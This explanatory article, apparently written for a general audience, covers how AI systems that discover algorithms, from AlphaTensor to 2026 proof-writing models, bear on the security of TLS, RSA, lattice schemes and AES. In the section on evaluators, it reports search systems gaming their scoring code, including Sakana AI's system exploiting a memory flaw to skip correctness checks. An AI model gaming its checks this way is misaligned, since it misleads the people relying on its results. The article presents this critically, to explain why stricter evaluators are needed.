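# Security consequences of AI systems that discover new algorithms

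## Algorithms, attacks and the assumptions behind encryption

An algorithm is a finite, well-defined sequence of steps for solving a problem, such as long multiplication. For most of the history of computing, people found new algorithms by hand, but AI systems now find them too. These algorithm-discovery systems propose algorithms or mathematical constructions and keep those that pass a test. This matters for security because encryption works only if certain problems take too long to solve. Cryptography is the design of methods for keeping data secret and authentic, and cryptanalysis is the study of how to break them. In a joint statement of 5 December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Whether a new algorithm endangers a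 system in use depends on how much computing the algorithm needs at realistic problem sizes and which part of the system it attacks.

### Counting the cost of an algorithm

Computer scientists measure an algorithm by the number of basic steps it takes on an input of a given size. Long multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes about n² single-digit products, because every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other. In 1960 Anatoly Karatsuba found a faster method, disproving Andrey Kolmogorov's conjecture that no method could do fundamentally better. Karatsuba's method replaces one long multiplication with three of half the length, where the obvious approach needs four. Applying it repeatedly to the smaller multiplications reduces the number of single-digit products to about n^1.585.

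Exponents of this kind describe asymptotic complexity, which is how an algorithm's running time grows as its input grows without limit. They leave out constant factors, which can be large. Concrete complexity is the number of operations an algorithm needs at the input sizes people use. For example, suppose an old method takes n² steps and a new one takes 1,000 × n^1.5. The new method has lower asymptotic complexity, but at n = 10,000 it takes a billion steps, while the old method takes 100 million. The new method is faster only when n is greater than 1,000,000.

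Real algorithms show the same pattern. The Schönhage–Strassen multiplication algorithm of 1971 is asymptotically faster than Karatsuba's, but in practice it is faster only for numbers above roughly 10,000 to 100,000 decimal digits. The large numbers in ordinary RSA encryption have 617 digits. Some algorithms, which computer scientists call "galactic", are the fastest known in theory but would outperform the alternatives only on inputs too large ever to occur.

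Overheads matter much less when the work one algorithm requires grows exponentially and the work another requires does not. DeepTech's *AI的下一个数学突破会是密码学的噩梦吗？* (2026), a Chinese article on AI and cryptography, compares an algorithm that takes n² steps with one that takes 2^n. If n rises from 10 to 100, the first takes 100 times as many steps, while the second takes 2^90 times as many, a number with 28 digits. Cryptographers look for problems in which the legitimate user's work grows slowly and the work required for every known attack grows much faster.

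### One visit to a website

The small padlock that may appear in a browser indicates that the device is setting up a secure connection built on mathematical puzzles, as the cryptographer Ben-Sasson (2026) explains in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*. The protocol behind this connection is Transport Layer Security (TLS), and Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* specifies each step.

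The browser begins by sending a random number, a list of the ciphers it supports and a "key share", which is a public value computed from a fresh secret. The server replies with a key share of its own. Each side then combines its secret with the other side's public value, and both arrive at the same key. An eavesdropper sees both public values but cannot work out the key, provided the underlying mathematical problem is hard. From then on, the two sides encrypt what they send.

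The browser must still verify who is at the other end, so the server sends a certificate in which an organisation that the browser trusts vouches for the server's public key. The server also sends a digital signature over the whole exchange, which only the holder of the matching private key can produce and anyone with the public key can check. Once the check succeeds, the server sends the web page encrypted with a symmetric cipher, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. Symmetric ciphers are used for most of the data because they are fast.

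Public-key encryption also uses a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. In older versions of TLS, the browser could choose a secret and encrypt it with the server's long-term RSA public key. TLS 1.3 removed that option so that someone who later steals the matching private key cannot use it to decrypt old recorded traffic. Newer extensions bring back public-key encryption. The browser sends a fresh public key as its key share, and the server uses that key to send back a secret.

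An attacker who can break the key exchange can read the traffic, including traffic recorded earlier. An attacker who can forge signatures can impersonate the website but gains no direct access to earlier traffic.

### The problems underneath

RSA encryption depends on the difficulty of factoring. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product is hard. A toy version uses the primes 3 and 11. The owner of the key publishes their product, 33, and an exponent, 3. To encrypt the number 4, a sender raises it to the third power, which gives 64, then divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 31. The owner, who knows the primes, can calculate a private exponent, 7. Raising 31 to the seventh power and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 × 11 can also calculate the private exponent. Nobody has published a feasible way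 to factor the product when the primes have about 308 digits each.

Elliptic-curve cryptography uses the points that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and a rule for adding two points to get a third. Adding a point to itself k times is quick even when k is enormous, because repeated doubling reduces the work to a few hundred steps. Finding k from the start and end points is hard. Both key shares and signatures use elliptic curves.

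A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. It is hard to find the grid point nearest to a given position, or the shortest step from one grid point to another, when only an awkward description of the grid is available. A person can see the answer on paper in two dimensions, but every known method is slow in several hundred. Structured lattices have extra algebraic symmetry, which makes encryption faster but may offer more ways to attack it. They underlie ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that was the target of an attack found by AI.

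The security of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used symmetric cipher, does not rest on a single well-defined problem of this kind. AES scrambles a 128-bit block under a secret key by repeating a basic step, called a round, 10, 12 or 14 times depending on the key length. Its designers chose the step so that patterns in the input disappear quickly. Breaking AES means finding a way to exploit whatever pattern is left.

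### Bits of security

Cryptographers measure the difficulty of an attack in bits of security. A system has n bits of security if the best known attack on it needs about 2^n operations. For a good symmetric cipher, that attack takes nearly as many operations as trying every key. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tried 10^18 keys a second would need about 3.4 × 10^20 seconds, or about ten trillion years, to try them all.

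Each lost bit of security strength halves an attacker's work. The table applies the same imaginary machine to the strengths that *Recommendation for Key Management*, a NIST draft (Barker and Barker, 2025), assigns to common systems.

| Bits of security | Time at 10^18 operations a second | Systems at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | two weeks | RSA with a 1,024-bit number (80 bits at most) |
| 112 | about 160 million years | RSA with a 2,048-bit number |
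| 128 | about ten trillion years | RSA with a 3,072-bit number, 256-bit elliptic curves, AES with a 128-bit key |

An attack that reduced a system's security from 128 bits to 112 would thus be a major discovery but still leave the system out of reach. A further fall to 80 bits would bring it within reach. RSA needs much longer keys than AES for the same strength because the best factoring algorithms are far faster than trial and error. A connection is only as strong as its weakest part. Barker and Barker note that a 256-bit AES key gives no more than 128 bits of security if the two sides agreed on it through a method with only 128 bits of security.

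The measure depends on what one counts as an operation, and it usually leaves out memory. Barker and Barker also report that advances in cryptanalysis and the prospect of quantum computers have cast doubt on using one number for very different kinds of algorithm. For its newer standards, NIST instead uses five categories, each defined by comparing the resources needed for an attack with those needed to break a reference cipher or hash function (a function that condenses data into a short fingerprint).

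### Assumptions and the evidence for them

Nobody has proved that factoring or the elliptic-curve and lattice problems are hard, or that AES has no shortcut. Each of these claims is a security assumption, which is an unproved belief that the mathematical problem behind a cryptographic system takes too long to solve. A proof would have to rule out every fast algorithm, including those no one has thought of.

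A proof that no fast factoring algorithm exists would also settle P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, by showing that P and NP differ. Factoring is such a problem because a computer can check a factorization quickly by multiplying the factors. If P equalled NP, a fast factoring algorithm would therefore exist, at least in the asymptotic sense.

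Specialists disagree about how close a proof of P ≠ NP is. According to DeepTech, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in November 2026 that, after the recent run of AI results in mathematics, a proof felt near for the first time. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a post on the blog Computational Complexity dated 3 December 2026, Lance Fortnow expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine", because the field has no good approach.

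Settling whether P equals NP would not necessarily settle whether encryption is secure. A proof that P ≠ NP would not show that factoring is hard, since factoring may not be among the hardest problems in NP. Nor would it show that typical keys are hard to find, which is what users need. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity that P could also equal NP through an algorithm too slow ever to use.

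Cryptographers can often prove that anyone who could break a certain scheme could also solve a certain problem. Such proofs rule out whole classes of attack, but *Cryptographic Assumptions* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2015) points out that they are only as good as the assumptions behind them. A more rigorous proof still depends on those assumptions. Formal proofs are written so that a program such as Lean can check every step. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. DeepTech reports that the formal version runs to 17 million lines and that several independent programs verified it. A formal proof can likewise establish that an attack works within a stated number of steps. To prove formally that no better attack exists, someone must first find an argument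 for that claim, and nobody has found one for the problems that encryption relies on.

The remaining evidence is the record of failed attacks, and AES has one of the best. NIST selected it in 2000 through an open competition, and cryptanalysts have worked on it ever since. Much of that work concerns reduced-round ciphers, which are weakened versions that repeat the basic step fewer times. *Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Mouha, 2021), a survey for NIST, lists an attack on 7 of the 10 rounds of AES with a 128-bit key that takes time equivalent to 2^99 encryptions. Against all 10 rounds, the best attacks in the survey take about 2^126. They still try every key but do less work on each, which makes them about four times faster than an ordinary exhaustive search. The rounds beyond the reach of much faster attacks form a safety margin, although Mouha cautions that no single figure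 can measure security. Kara, in *New Security Proofs and Complexity Records for Advanced Encryption Standard*, also attributes the consensus on AES to decades of reduced-round cryptanalysis rather than formal mathematical proof.

This kind of evidence depends on who did the attacking. It establishes that skilled people looked for a shortcut with the tools they had and did not publish one. A new and capable kind of searcher can therefore quickly weaken the case for an old system by breaking it, or strengthen the case by failing to. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that confidence should come from the ability of systems to withstand scrutiny and to evolve. Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, welcomes AI as a further source of that scrutiny.

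### Mathematical flaws and software bugs

An encryption system can fail even when its mathematics is sound. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, a widely used software library for TLS. It allowed attackers to extract secret keys, including AES keys, from servers remotely. AES was not at fault, and a corrected version of the library fixed the bug. Other software leaks information about its key through the time it takes to run, or generates keys that are too easy to guess.

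A flaw in the mathematics of an encryption algorithm is present in every correct implementation. Programmers cannot remove it by correcting the code, so users have to move to longer keys, if those help, or to another algorithm. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported are of this kind. The companies say they lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, which means the exposure came before the discovery. AI systems that search for software bugs also raise security questions, but those are a separate subject from the discovery of algorithms.

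### What a quantum computer would change

A quantum computer uses quantum-mechanical effects to run algorithms that an ordinary computer cannot run efficiently. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published one that would factor large numbers quickly, and a variant solves the elliptic-curve problem. RSA and elliptic-curve systems fall short of even the lowest of NIST's five categories because, according to Barker and Barker, a quantum computer could break them with few resources compared with a search for a 128-bit key. Longer keys would help little, because the work required for the quantum attack grows slowly with key length. Symmetric ciphers are less exposed, because the best general quantum search still needs about the square root of the usual number of trials, and a 256-bit key makes up for that reduction.

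Nobody has publicly demonstrated a quantum computer large enough for these attacks. But an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it when such a machine exists, so data that must stay secret for decades is already at risk. Post-quantum cryptography, which includes ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, is meant to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. Cryptographers have studied the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA for much less time than they have studied factoring. This is one argument for hybrid encryption, which uses two schemes with different mathematical foundations so that an attacker must break both. It is also an argument for crypto-agility, the ability to replace a cryptographic algorithm quickly without rebuilding the system around it.

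## How automated search finds new algorithms

Most algorithm-discovery systems run a loop. A generator proposes candidate algorithms, an evaluator (an automatic test) scores each one, and the system keeps the highest scorers and varies them to make the next batch. A final check confirms that the chosen algorithm works before anyone relies on it. The best-known systems of 2022 to 2025 all followed this pattern, and each problem needed its own evaluator. In 2026 general-purpose AI models began to produce results of much wider scope, because they write proofs as well as programs.

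### The parts of the loop and how they fail

Matrix multiplication is a common target for such searches. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and multiplying two of them means combining each row of one with each column of the other. The textbook method for two 2-by-2 matrices takes eight multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven, though it uses more additions. A search program can represent each candidate method as a list of multiplications with instructions for adding up the results. The evaluator then checks that the sums are right and counts the multiplications.

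The savings from a faster multiplication method grow with the size of the matrices. A 4-by-4 matrix is also a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 blocks, so Strassen's method needs seven multiplications of blocks. Each of those takes seven multiplications of numbers, for a total of 49, compared with 64 for the textbook method. Virginia Vassilevska Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, said in Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) that people cannot look at a 100-by-100 matrix and think of the best method, but a fast method for small matrices also yields one for large matrices. Applied repeatedly to smaller and smaller blocks, Strassen's method multiplies two n-by-n matrices in about n^2.81 steps instead of n³.

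Both the generator and the selection step can limit what the search finds. A generator can only propose methods that its format can express, so one restricted to small whole-number coefficients will never propose a method that needs a fraction. Selection can narrow the search too early if near-copies of a few good candidates fill the pool. Designers often counter this by running several separate populations and occasionally replacing the weakest ones.

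The evaluator causes the most problems. It may test only some inputs and so pass an incorrect algorithm. It may also measure a proxy, such as the number of multiplications when users care about running time. A search that tries many thousands of candidates tends to find any gap between the score and the goal, and selection then favours the candidates that exploit it. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced large speed-ups from a system that evolved programs for graphics processors, but outside users found that some of the programs ran slower than the originals. The company acknowledged that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let some candidates avoid the correctness check.

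Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues (2025) met the same difficulty in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, when they applied one of Google DeepMind's systems to dozens of mathematical problems. Some high-scoring answers were degenerate cases that satisfied the scoring code without solving the intended problem, and others exploited lenient treatment of rounding errors. The team responded by writing stricter evaluators, for example with exact arithmetic.

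A final check helps only if it can catch errors that the evaluator misses. Rerunning the same test code would have confirmed Sakana's faulty results. A proof, or a separate program written from the problem's definition, gives better evidence.

### From AlphaTensor to AlphaEvolve

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaTensor, a Google DeepMind system that searches for matrix multiplication methods by playing a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional table that records which products of entries belong in which entry of the answer. For 4-by-4 matrices, it has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 cells. Each move subtracts a simple pattern that corresponds to one multiplication, and loses the player a point. The player wins when every cell is zero. A neural network learned to suggest moves by playing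 the game, and a tree search looked ahead from its suggestions.

The evaluator is exact because any sequence of moves that empties the table is a correct algorithm, and the number of moves is the number of multiplications it uses. The search is difficult because each move in the 4-by-4 game has about 2.8 × 10^14 patterns to choose from in arithmetic modulo 2, which uses only 0 and 1 and sets 1 + 1 = 0.

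In arithmetic modulo 2, AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices with 47 multiplications, two fewer than Strassen's method. The result does not carry over to ordinary numbers, because it relies on addition and subtraction being the same operation. Within days, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer of Johannes Kepler University Linz reduced the number of multiplications for 5-by-5 matrices modulo 2 from AlphaTensor's 96 to 95.

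AlphaDev searched for assembly code, the elementary instructions that a processor carries out, to sort very short lists. Larger sorting programs repeat this step many times. The system added one instruction at a time, and the evaluator rewarded correct output on test inputs and short or fast code. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi, Zhernov and colleagues, 2023) reports a routine for three elements with 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the human benchmark, and one for five elements with 42, compared with 46.

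Testing can show whether a routine is correct for lists this short. A routine that only compares and moves values depends only on their order, and five values can be in 541 orders, including ties. DeepMind's engineers translated the routines into C++ and submitted them to libc++, a standard C++ library, whose maintainers reviewed the change in public before accepting it. The company measured speed gains of up to 70% for lists of five elements but only about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000, where the short routines do little of the sorting.

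Later reviewers pointed out that part of the speedup did not come from AlphaDev's discovery. The new library code also removed branches, the points at which a processor must guess which instruction comes next, and programmers already knew that this speeds up short sorts. Cassio Neri's 2023 note *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* gives a better three-element routine.

FunSearch replaced the specially trained network with a large language model that writes programs. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain, Novikov and colleagues (2023) applied it to cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points with no three on a line, in a space where each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. The card game Set is the four-dimensional version. It has 81 cards, and a player can lay out at most 20 without making a "set" of three. In eight dimensions there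 are 6,561 points, and the largest previously known cap set had 496.

FunSearch searched over functions rather than directly over collections of points. A fixed program built each collection one point at a time, and a language model kept rewriting the function that decided which point to try next. The system found a cap set of size 512. Checking it takes a fraction of a second, because any two points determine the third point on their line, and 512 points form only 130,816 pairs. The check shows that a cap set of this size exists, but not whether a larger one does.

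*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor to FunSearch. The system used stronger language models to revise whole programs instead of a single function, and users could attach any evaluator that ran automatically. For matrix multiplication, it evolved a program that searched for methods by numerical optimization and rounded the answers to exact values. This produced a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first method to beat Strassen's 49 in ordinary arithmetic that also works on matrices split into blocks.

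The condition about blocks rules out a method that Abraham Waksman published in 1970, which needs only 46 multiplications but assumes that a × b equals b × a. That rule holds for numbers but not for matrices, so Waksman's method cannot multiply blocks and gives no compounding gain. In June 2025 Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic simplified AlphaEvolve's result with a method that uses 48 multiplications and does not use complex numbers.

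### Models that write proofs

All four systems produced objects that a program could test directly. Such tests can show that a method with 48 multiplications exists. Showing that 47 is impossible requires a proof, because the claim covers every possible method. Proof checkers such as Lean allow a computer to test proofs, so they can also serve as evaluators.

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports the first large test of this arrangement on open problems. A basic agent had a language model write a formal proof, checked it with Lean and tried again if the check failed. The most capable agent solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars a problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. The basic agent solved the same nine Erdős problems but cost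 more on the hardest ones.

Also in May 2026, an internal OpenAI model settled a much better-known Erdős problem. Erdős had conjectured in 1946 that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane grows barely faster than n. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that the model refuted this by using algebraic number theory to construct sets of points with n^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε is about 10^-38. That gain is far too small to notice at any realistic n, but the construction gave others an approach to build on, and the mathematician Will Sawin soon raised the exponent to about 1.014.

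On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 problems. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an internal frontier model and puts the average effort at roughly three hours of "thinking" by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium chatbot service. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from one prompt to one agent. So, unlike FunSearch, these runs kept no large population of candidates. The model does much of the proposing, testing and discarding within its own reasoning.

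Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the whole release in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the release covers 372 of them, a success rate of about 9%. It lists 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, the kind of object the older systems were built to find. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the computing cost $100 to $1,000 per result.

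The final check is harder when the product is a proof. About 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean version. According to the selection *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the notes to OpenAI's collection warn that some of the others "could have issues". By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement matches what mathematicians meant. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet made that comparison for the October results.

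People can read the papers instead, but this is slow. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz found one of them impossible to read without AI help. So a correct proof can be public for weeks before any person understands its ideas well enough to judge what else they might be used for.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

One of the October results reopened the problem that AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve had worked on. Researchers describe the asymptotic cost of matrix multiplication by a number ω, the smallest exponent for which two n-by-n matrices can be multiplied in about n^ω steps, allowing an arbitrarily small margin in the exponent. The textbook method gives 3 and Strassen's gives 2.81. Decades of work had lowered the best known upper bound to about 2.371 by 2024 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI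 Claims, and Not 2*). The product has n² entries, so ω cannot be less than 2, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

OpenAI's model first lowered the bound on the matrix multiplication exponent to below 2.258 for complex numbers and then, in a preprint of 2 October, to 9/4 (2.25). Others quickly reproduced this result. Rafael Pass gave an independent proof that constructs the method, and Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam extended the bound to every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 27 October 2026) explains the method and gives a concrete algorithm.

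Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam also showed that this kind of argument cannot give an exponent below 9/4. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no other method can either, so ω is exactly 9/4.

The proof is by contradiction. If some algorithm beat 9/4 by a fixed margin, it could shrink certain networks of small components, each handling at most three bits, that test whether the words in a list are all different. Repeating this step would keep shrinking the networks. But a separate argument shows that they cannot shrink below a certain size, so no such algorithm exists. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, found this the more surprising of the two bounds because he had never expected proving that ω exceeds 2 to be much easier than proving that P ≠ NP.

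The table works out n raised to each exponent for n = 10,000, without constant factors.

| Method | Exponent | Steps for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 3 | 10^12 |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 1.7 × 10^11 |
| AlphaEvolve's 4-by-4 method, repeated | 2.792 | 1.5 × 10^11 |
| AlphaTensor's 4-by-4 method, repeated (modulo 2 only) | 2.777 | 1.3 × 10^11 |
| Best known in 2024 | 2.371 | 3 × 10^9 |
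| OpenAI, 2026 | 2.25 | 10^9 |

For 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, going from n³ to n^2.25 divides the operation count by a thousand, ignoring constant factors. Most of that gain was already available on paper before 2026, but nobody used it because the constants in the record-holding methods were far too large. OpenAI's method improves on the 2024 record by a factor of only about three at this size, again ignoring constants. AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve reduced the number of multiplications for particular small sizes, but never approached the record exponent.

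The November proof also shows that multiplying n-by-n matrices of any size takes at least n^2.25 / 2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. This lower bound is half a billion for n = 10,000 but only 12 for 4-by-4 matrices, far below the 48 multiplications in AlphaEvolve's method. Knowing the exact exponent is therefore of little use in determining the best method for small matrices.

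OpenAI formalized the result in Lean, though the formal version covers slightly less than the paper. It counts additions, subtractions and multiplications but has no division, and it proves the exponent but not the exact floor for each size. Maier read the formal statement and found it short and clear. On 5 December, Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reported a complete rebuild of the Lean proof. The proof passed two separately written checkers, which guards against a bug in either one.

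OpenAI's growing collection held 730 manuscripts on 375 groups of problems by 25 November, according to the Chinese news report *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (凤凰网, 2026). The report also stresses that the new exponent does not make existing graphics processors faster.

### Fourier transforms and integer multiplication

The Fourier transform converts a list of N measurements, such as sound samples, into the strengths of the frequencies they contain. Since 1965 the standard method has been the fast Fourier transform, or FFT, which takes on the order of N log N steps. For a million samples, the base-2 logarithm is about 20. In October OpenAI's model lowered the number of steps to the order of N × (log N)^0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's", in Aaronson's words. The mathematician John Cook described this as faster only in a very theoretical sense in *Faster Fourier Transform* (2026).

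Seven weeks later, on 24 November, the same OpenAI programme proved that computing a Fourier transform of N values takes at least about N × √(log N) steps, and that barely more than that are enough. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that each step forms a weighted sum of two values already computed, with any weights. Earlier proofs that N log N steps are necessary relied on restrictions that OpenAI's lower bound does not need, such as the rule in a 1973 result by Jacques Morgenstern that no weight can be larger than one in absolute value.

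At a million samples the square root of log N is about 4.5, so even a perfect implementation would reduce the number of operations only by a factor of four or five, before constants. Maier expects practice to change very little. The proof is again about an operation count, which is only a proxy for running time. The model does not count moving data to and from memory, which takes up much of the running time of real FFT programs, and the weights may be enormous or sensitive to rounding errors.

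Outsiders could check the formal proof quickly. Within a day, a blogger who writes as Ikesan had rebuilt it on a desktop-class Apple chip, which took about four hours. To make sure the checker could reject a proof, Ikesan also changed the exponent in the theorem from 1/2 to 1/3, and the checker rejected the altered version.

Multiplying whole numbers had a similar barrier. In 2021 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published a method that multiplies two n-bit numbers in about n log n steps, which specialists widely believed to be the fastest possible. OpenAI's October release includes a method that takes about n × (log n)^(1−ε) steps, where ε is 2^-182. For numbers with 10^18 bits, the new formula gives a step count that is lower by less than one part in 10^54. To halve the count, n would have to be 2^(2^(2^182)).

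Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, considers the improvement enormous, pointing out that in the limit it exceeds all the progress made between 1971 and 2021, when successive records differed by factors that grow more slowly than any power of log n. After two weeks of hard work with an AI model as a guide, Harvey had understood only a small part of the paper proposing the algorithm and judged the result plausible. No Lean version existed on 20 October, and Harvey wrote that one would greatly increase confidence if an expert had checked the definitions and the statement.

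Aaronson wrote in a post that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he argued that people who come to understand the new ideas will find uses for some of them. The Fourier result gives this view some support, since an improvement too small to measure was followed within weeks by a much larger one.

### Which problems have a good evaluator

Automated search works by testing many candidates, so the time each evaluation takes limits how many it can try. A machine that scores one candidate per second can score a million in under twelve days, but the same search would take about 19,000 years if each candidate needed a week in a laboratory.

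An evaluator's reliability matters as much as the amount of computation it needs. Suppose one candidate in a million is a real improvement, and the evaluator wrongly passes one bad candidate in 10,000. A search through a million candidates will then produce about a hundred false successes for each real one. The actual ratio is likely to be worse, because the search goes on to generate more candidates like the bad ones that passed. Exact tests, such as adding up a table of products or running a proof checker, avoid most of this problem.

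General-purpose models loosen the first constraint, since an agent that reasons well needs fewer attempts. They make the second more pressing, because a model that works on 4,000 problems will also produce many convincing but wrong arguments, and specialists would need years to sort them by hand.

Evaluators also differ in whether they give partial credit. AlphaTensor could learn from a method that used 50 multiplications on its way to one that used 47. Some problems don't allow partial credit. For example, a guess at an AES key that is wrong in a single bit produces output that looks as random as any other wrong guess, as the designers of AES intended. Trying to find a key by gradually improving a guess is therefore hopeless, but a search could gradually improve a method of attack, because one method can be measurably better than another.

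In several branches of cryptanalysis, researchers can test a proposed attack quickly and exactly. A website's visitor must be able to verify a digital signature in a moment, so anyone can check just as quickly whether a forgery succeeds. Researchers can check a proposed factorization with one multiplication, and a recovered key by trying to decrypt the message with it. They can also create as many practice cases as they like by generating keys themselves, and they can weaken a system by degrees, with smaller numbers or fewer rounds, so that they can see partial progress. The AI agents that attacked HAWK and a shortened version of AES worked on problems of this kind.

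These tests cover only weakened versions of a system. Nobody can run an attack that needs 2^100 operations, so researchers have to prove or extrapolate how much computation it would take against the full system. Extrapolation can mislead, because a shortcut that works on a weakened system may fail when a few more rounds are added. An automatic test also doesn't help show that a system has no weakness.

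## When a faster algorithm weakens a security system

A new algorithm can break a record, or even settle a famous conjecture, without making any encrypted message easier to read. To threaten a system in use, it must solve a problem that the system depends on, and do so for randomly generated keys. It must also outperform the best known attack at the sizes people use, with no more memory, data and hardware than an attacker could obtain. Most of the publicly known algorithms from AI systems fail at least one of these tests. The one that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 is among the most important results in the theory of computing, but it offers no gain on any input that a computer could store.

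### Whether a system depends on the problem

No encryption system relies on sorting being slow or on nobody having found a large cap set, so AlphaDev's sorting routines and FunSearch's cap set do not directly weaken any. Some attacks do sort long lists, but AlphaDev's small speedup on such lists reduces security by far less than one bit. Legitimate users and attackers both use Fourier transforms and integer multiplication, and specialists expect little or no practical gain from the new methods for either operation.

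A proof of something people already believed also gives an attacker little help. Some number-theoretic algorithms have guarantees that assume the Riemann hypothesis, but anyone could run those algorithms before the hypothesis was proved in November 2026.

Whether a faster algorithm weakens a system can depend on small differences between mathematical problems. Several post-quantum schemes rely on learning with errors (LWE), the problem of finding a list of secret numbers from many linear equations that are each slightly wrong. Without the errors, school algebra would be enough to find the numbers. ML-KEM relies on a variant called Module-LWE, in which the equations have extra algebraic structure.

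*A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, September 2026) gives a new algorithm for LWE with certain combinations of number range and error size. The algorithm runs in subexponential time, meaning that for any fixed c above zero, however small, it takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough. Its exponent is proportional to n / ln ln n. But its analysis requires equations chosen independently at random. The equations in Module-LWE depend on one another, so, as Hu points out, the result does not directly apply to ML-KEM.

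### Worst cases and random keys

Computer scientists usually judge how hard a problem is by its hardest input of each size, called the worst case. Worst-case hardness is not enough for encryption, because a program picks each key at random and nobody checks that it is one of the hard cases.

In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published an encryption scheme based on the subset-sum problem, which is to find numbers on a list that add up to a given total. The general problem is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Adi Shamir broke the basic scheme in 1982 without solving the general problem. He could do this because the scheme's keys were disguised versions of easy lists.

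A proof of worst-case hardness is not enough to protect a system, because an algorithm that fails on many inputs can still be a serious attack. A method that recovered one key in a thousand would expose thousands of users on a service with millions.

Lattice cryptography has a partial remedy. *SVP∞ Is NP-Hard for Power-of-two Cyclotomic Ideals* (2026) summarizes earlier proofs that anyone who could solve random instances of Module-LWE could also solve the hardest instances of certain problems on structured lattices. The proofs do not work in reverse, so a fast algorithm for those lattice problems would not automatically solve Module-LWE. They also describe difficulty as the problem size grows without limit, so designers choose key sizes based on how much computation the best known attacks require.

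### Memory, data and hardware

An attack can be impractical because it needs too much memory, even if it doesn't take too long. The central step in most attacks on lattice encryption is searching a lattice for short vectors, and there are two main ways to do this. Enumeration checks candidates one after another and needs little memory. Sieving keeps a very long list of vectors and combines pairs of them to get shorter ones. Bernstein (2024), in *Algorithms for attacking lattices*, quotes NIST's summary that enumeration takes more than exponential time, while sieving needs an exponential amount of memory.

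A basic sieve in 400 dimensions, roughly the size that matters for the smallest version of ML-KEM, stores about 2^83 vectors. At 100 bytes each, they would fill nearly fifty trillion 20-terabyte hard drives. Memory is also a problem for Hu's LWE algorithm, because its memory use grows as fast as its running time. But the algorithm needs only slightly more than n equations, which matters because a public key supplies a limited number.

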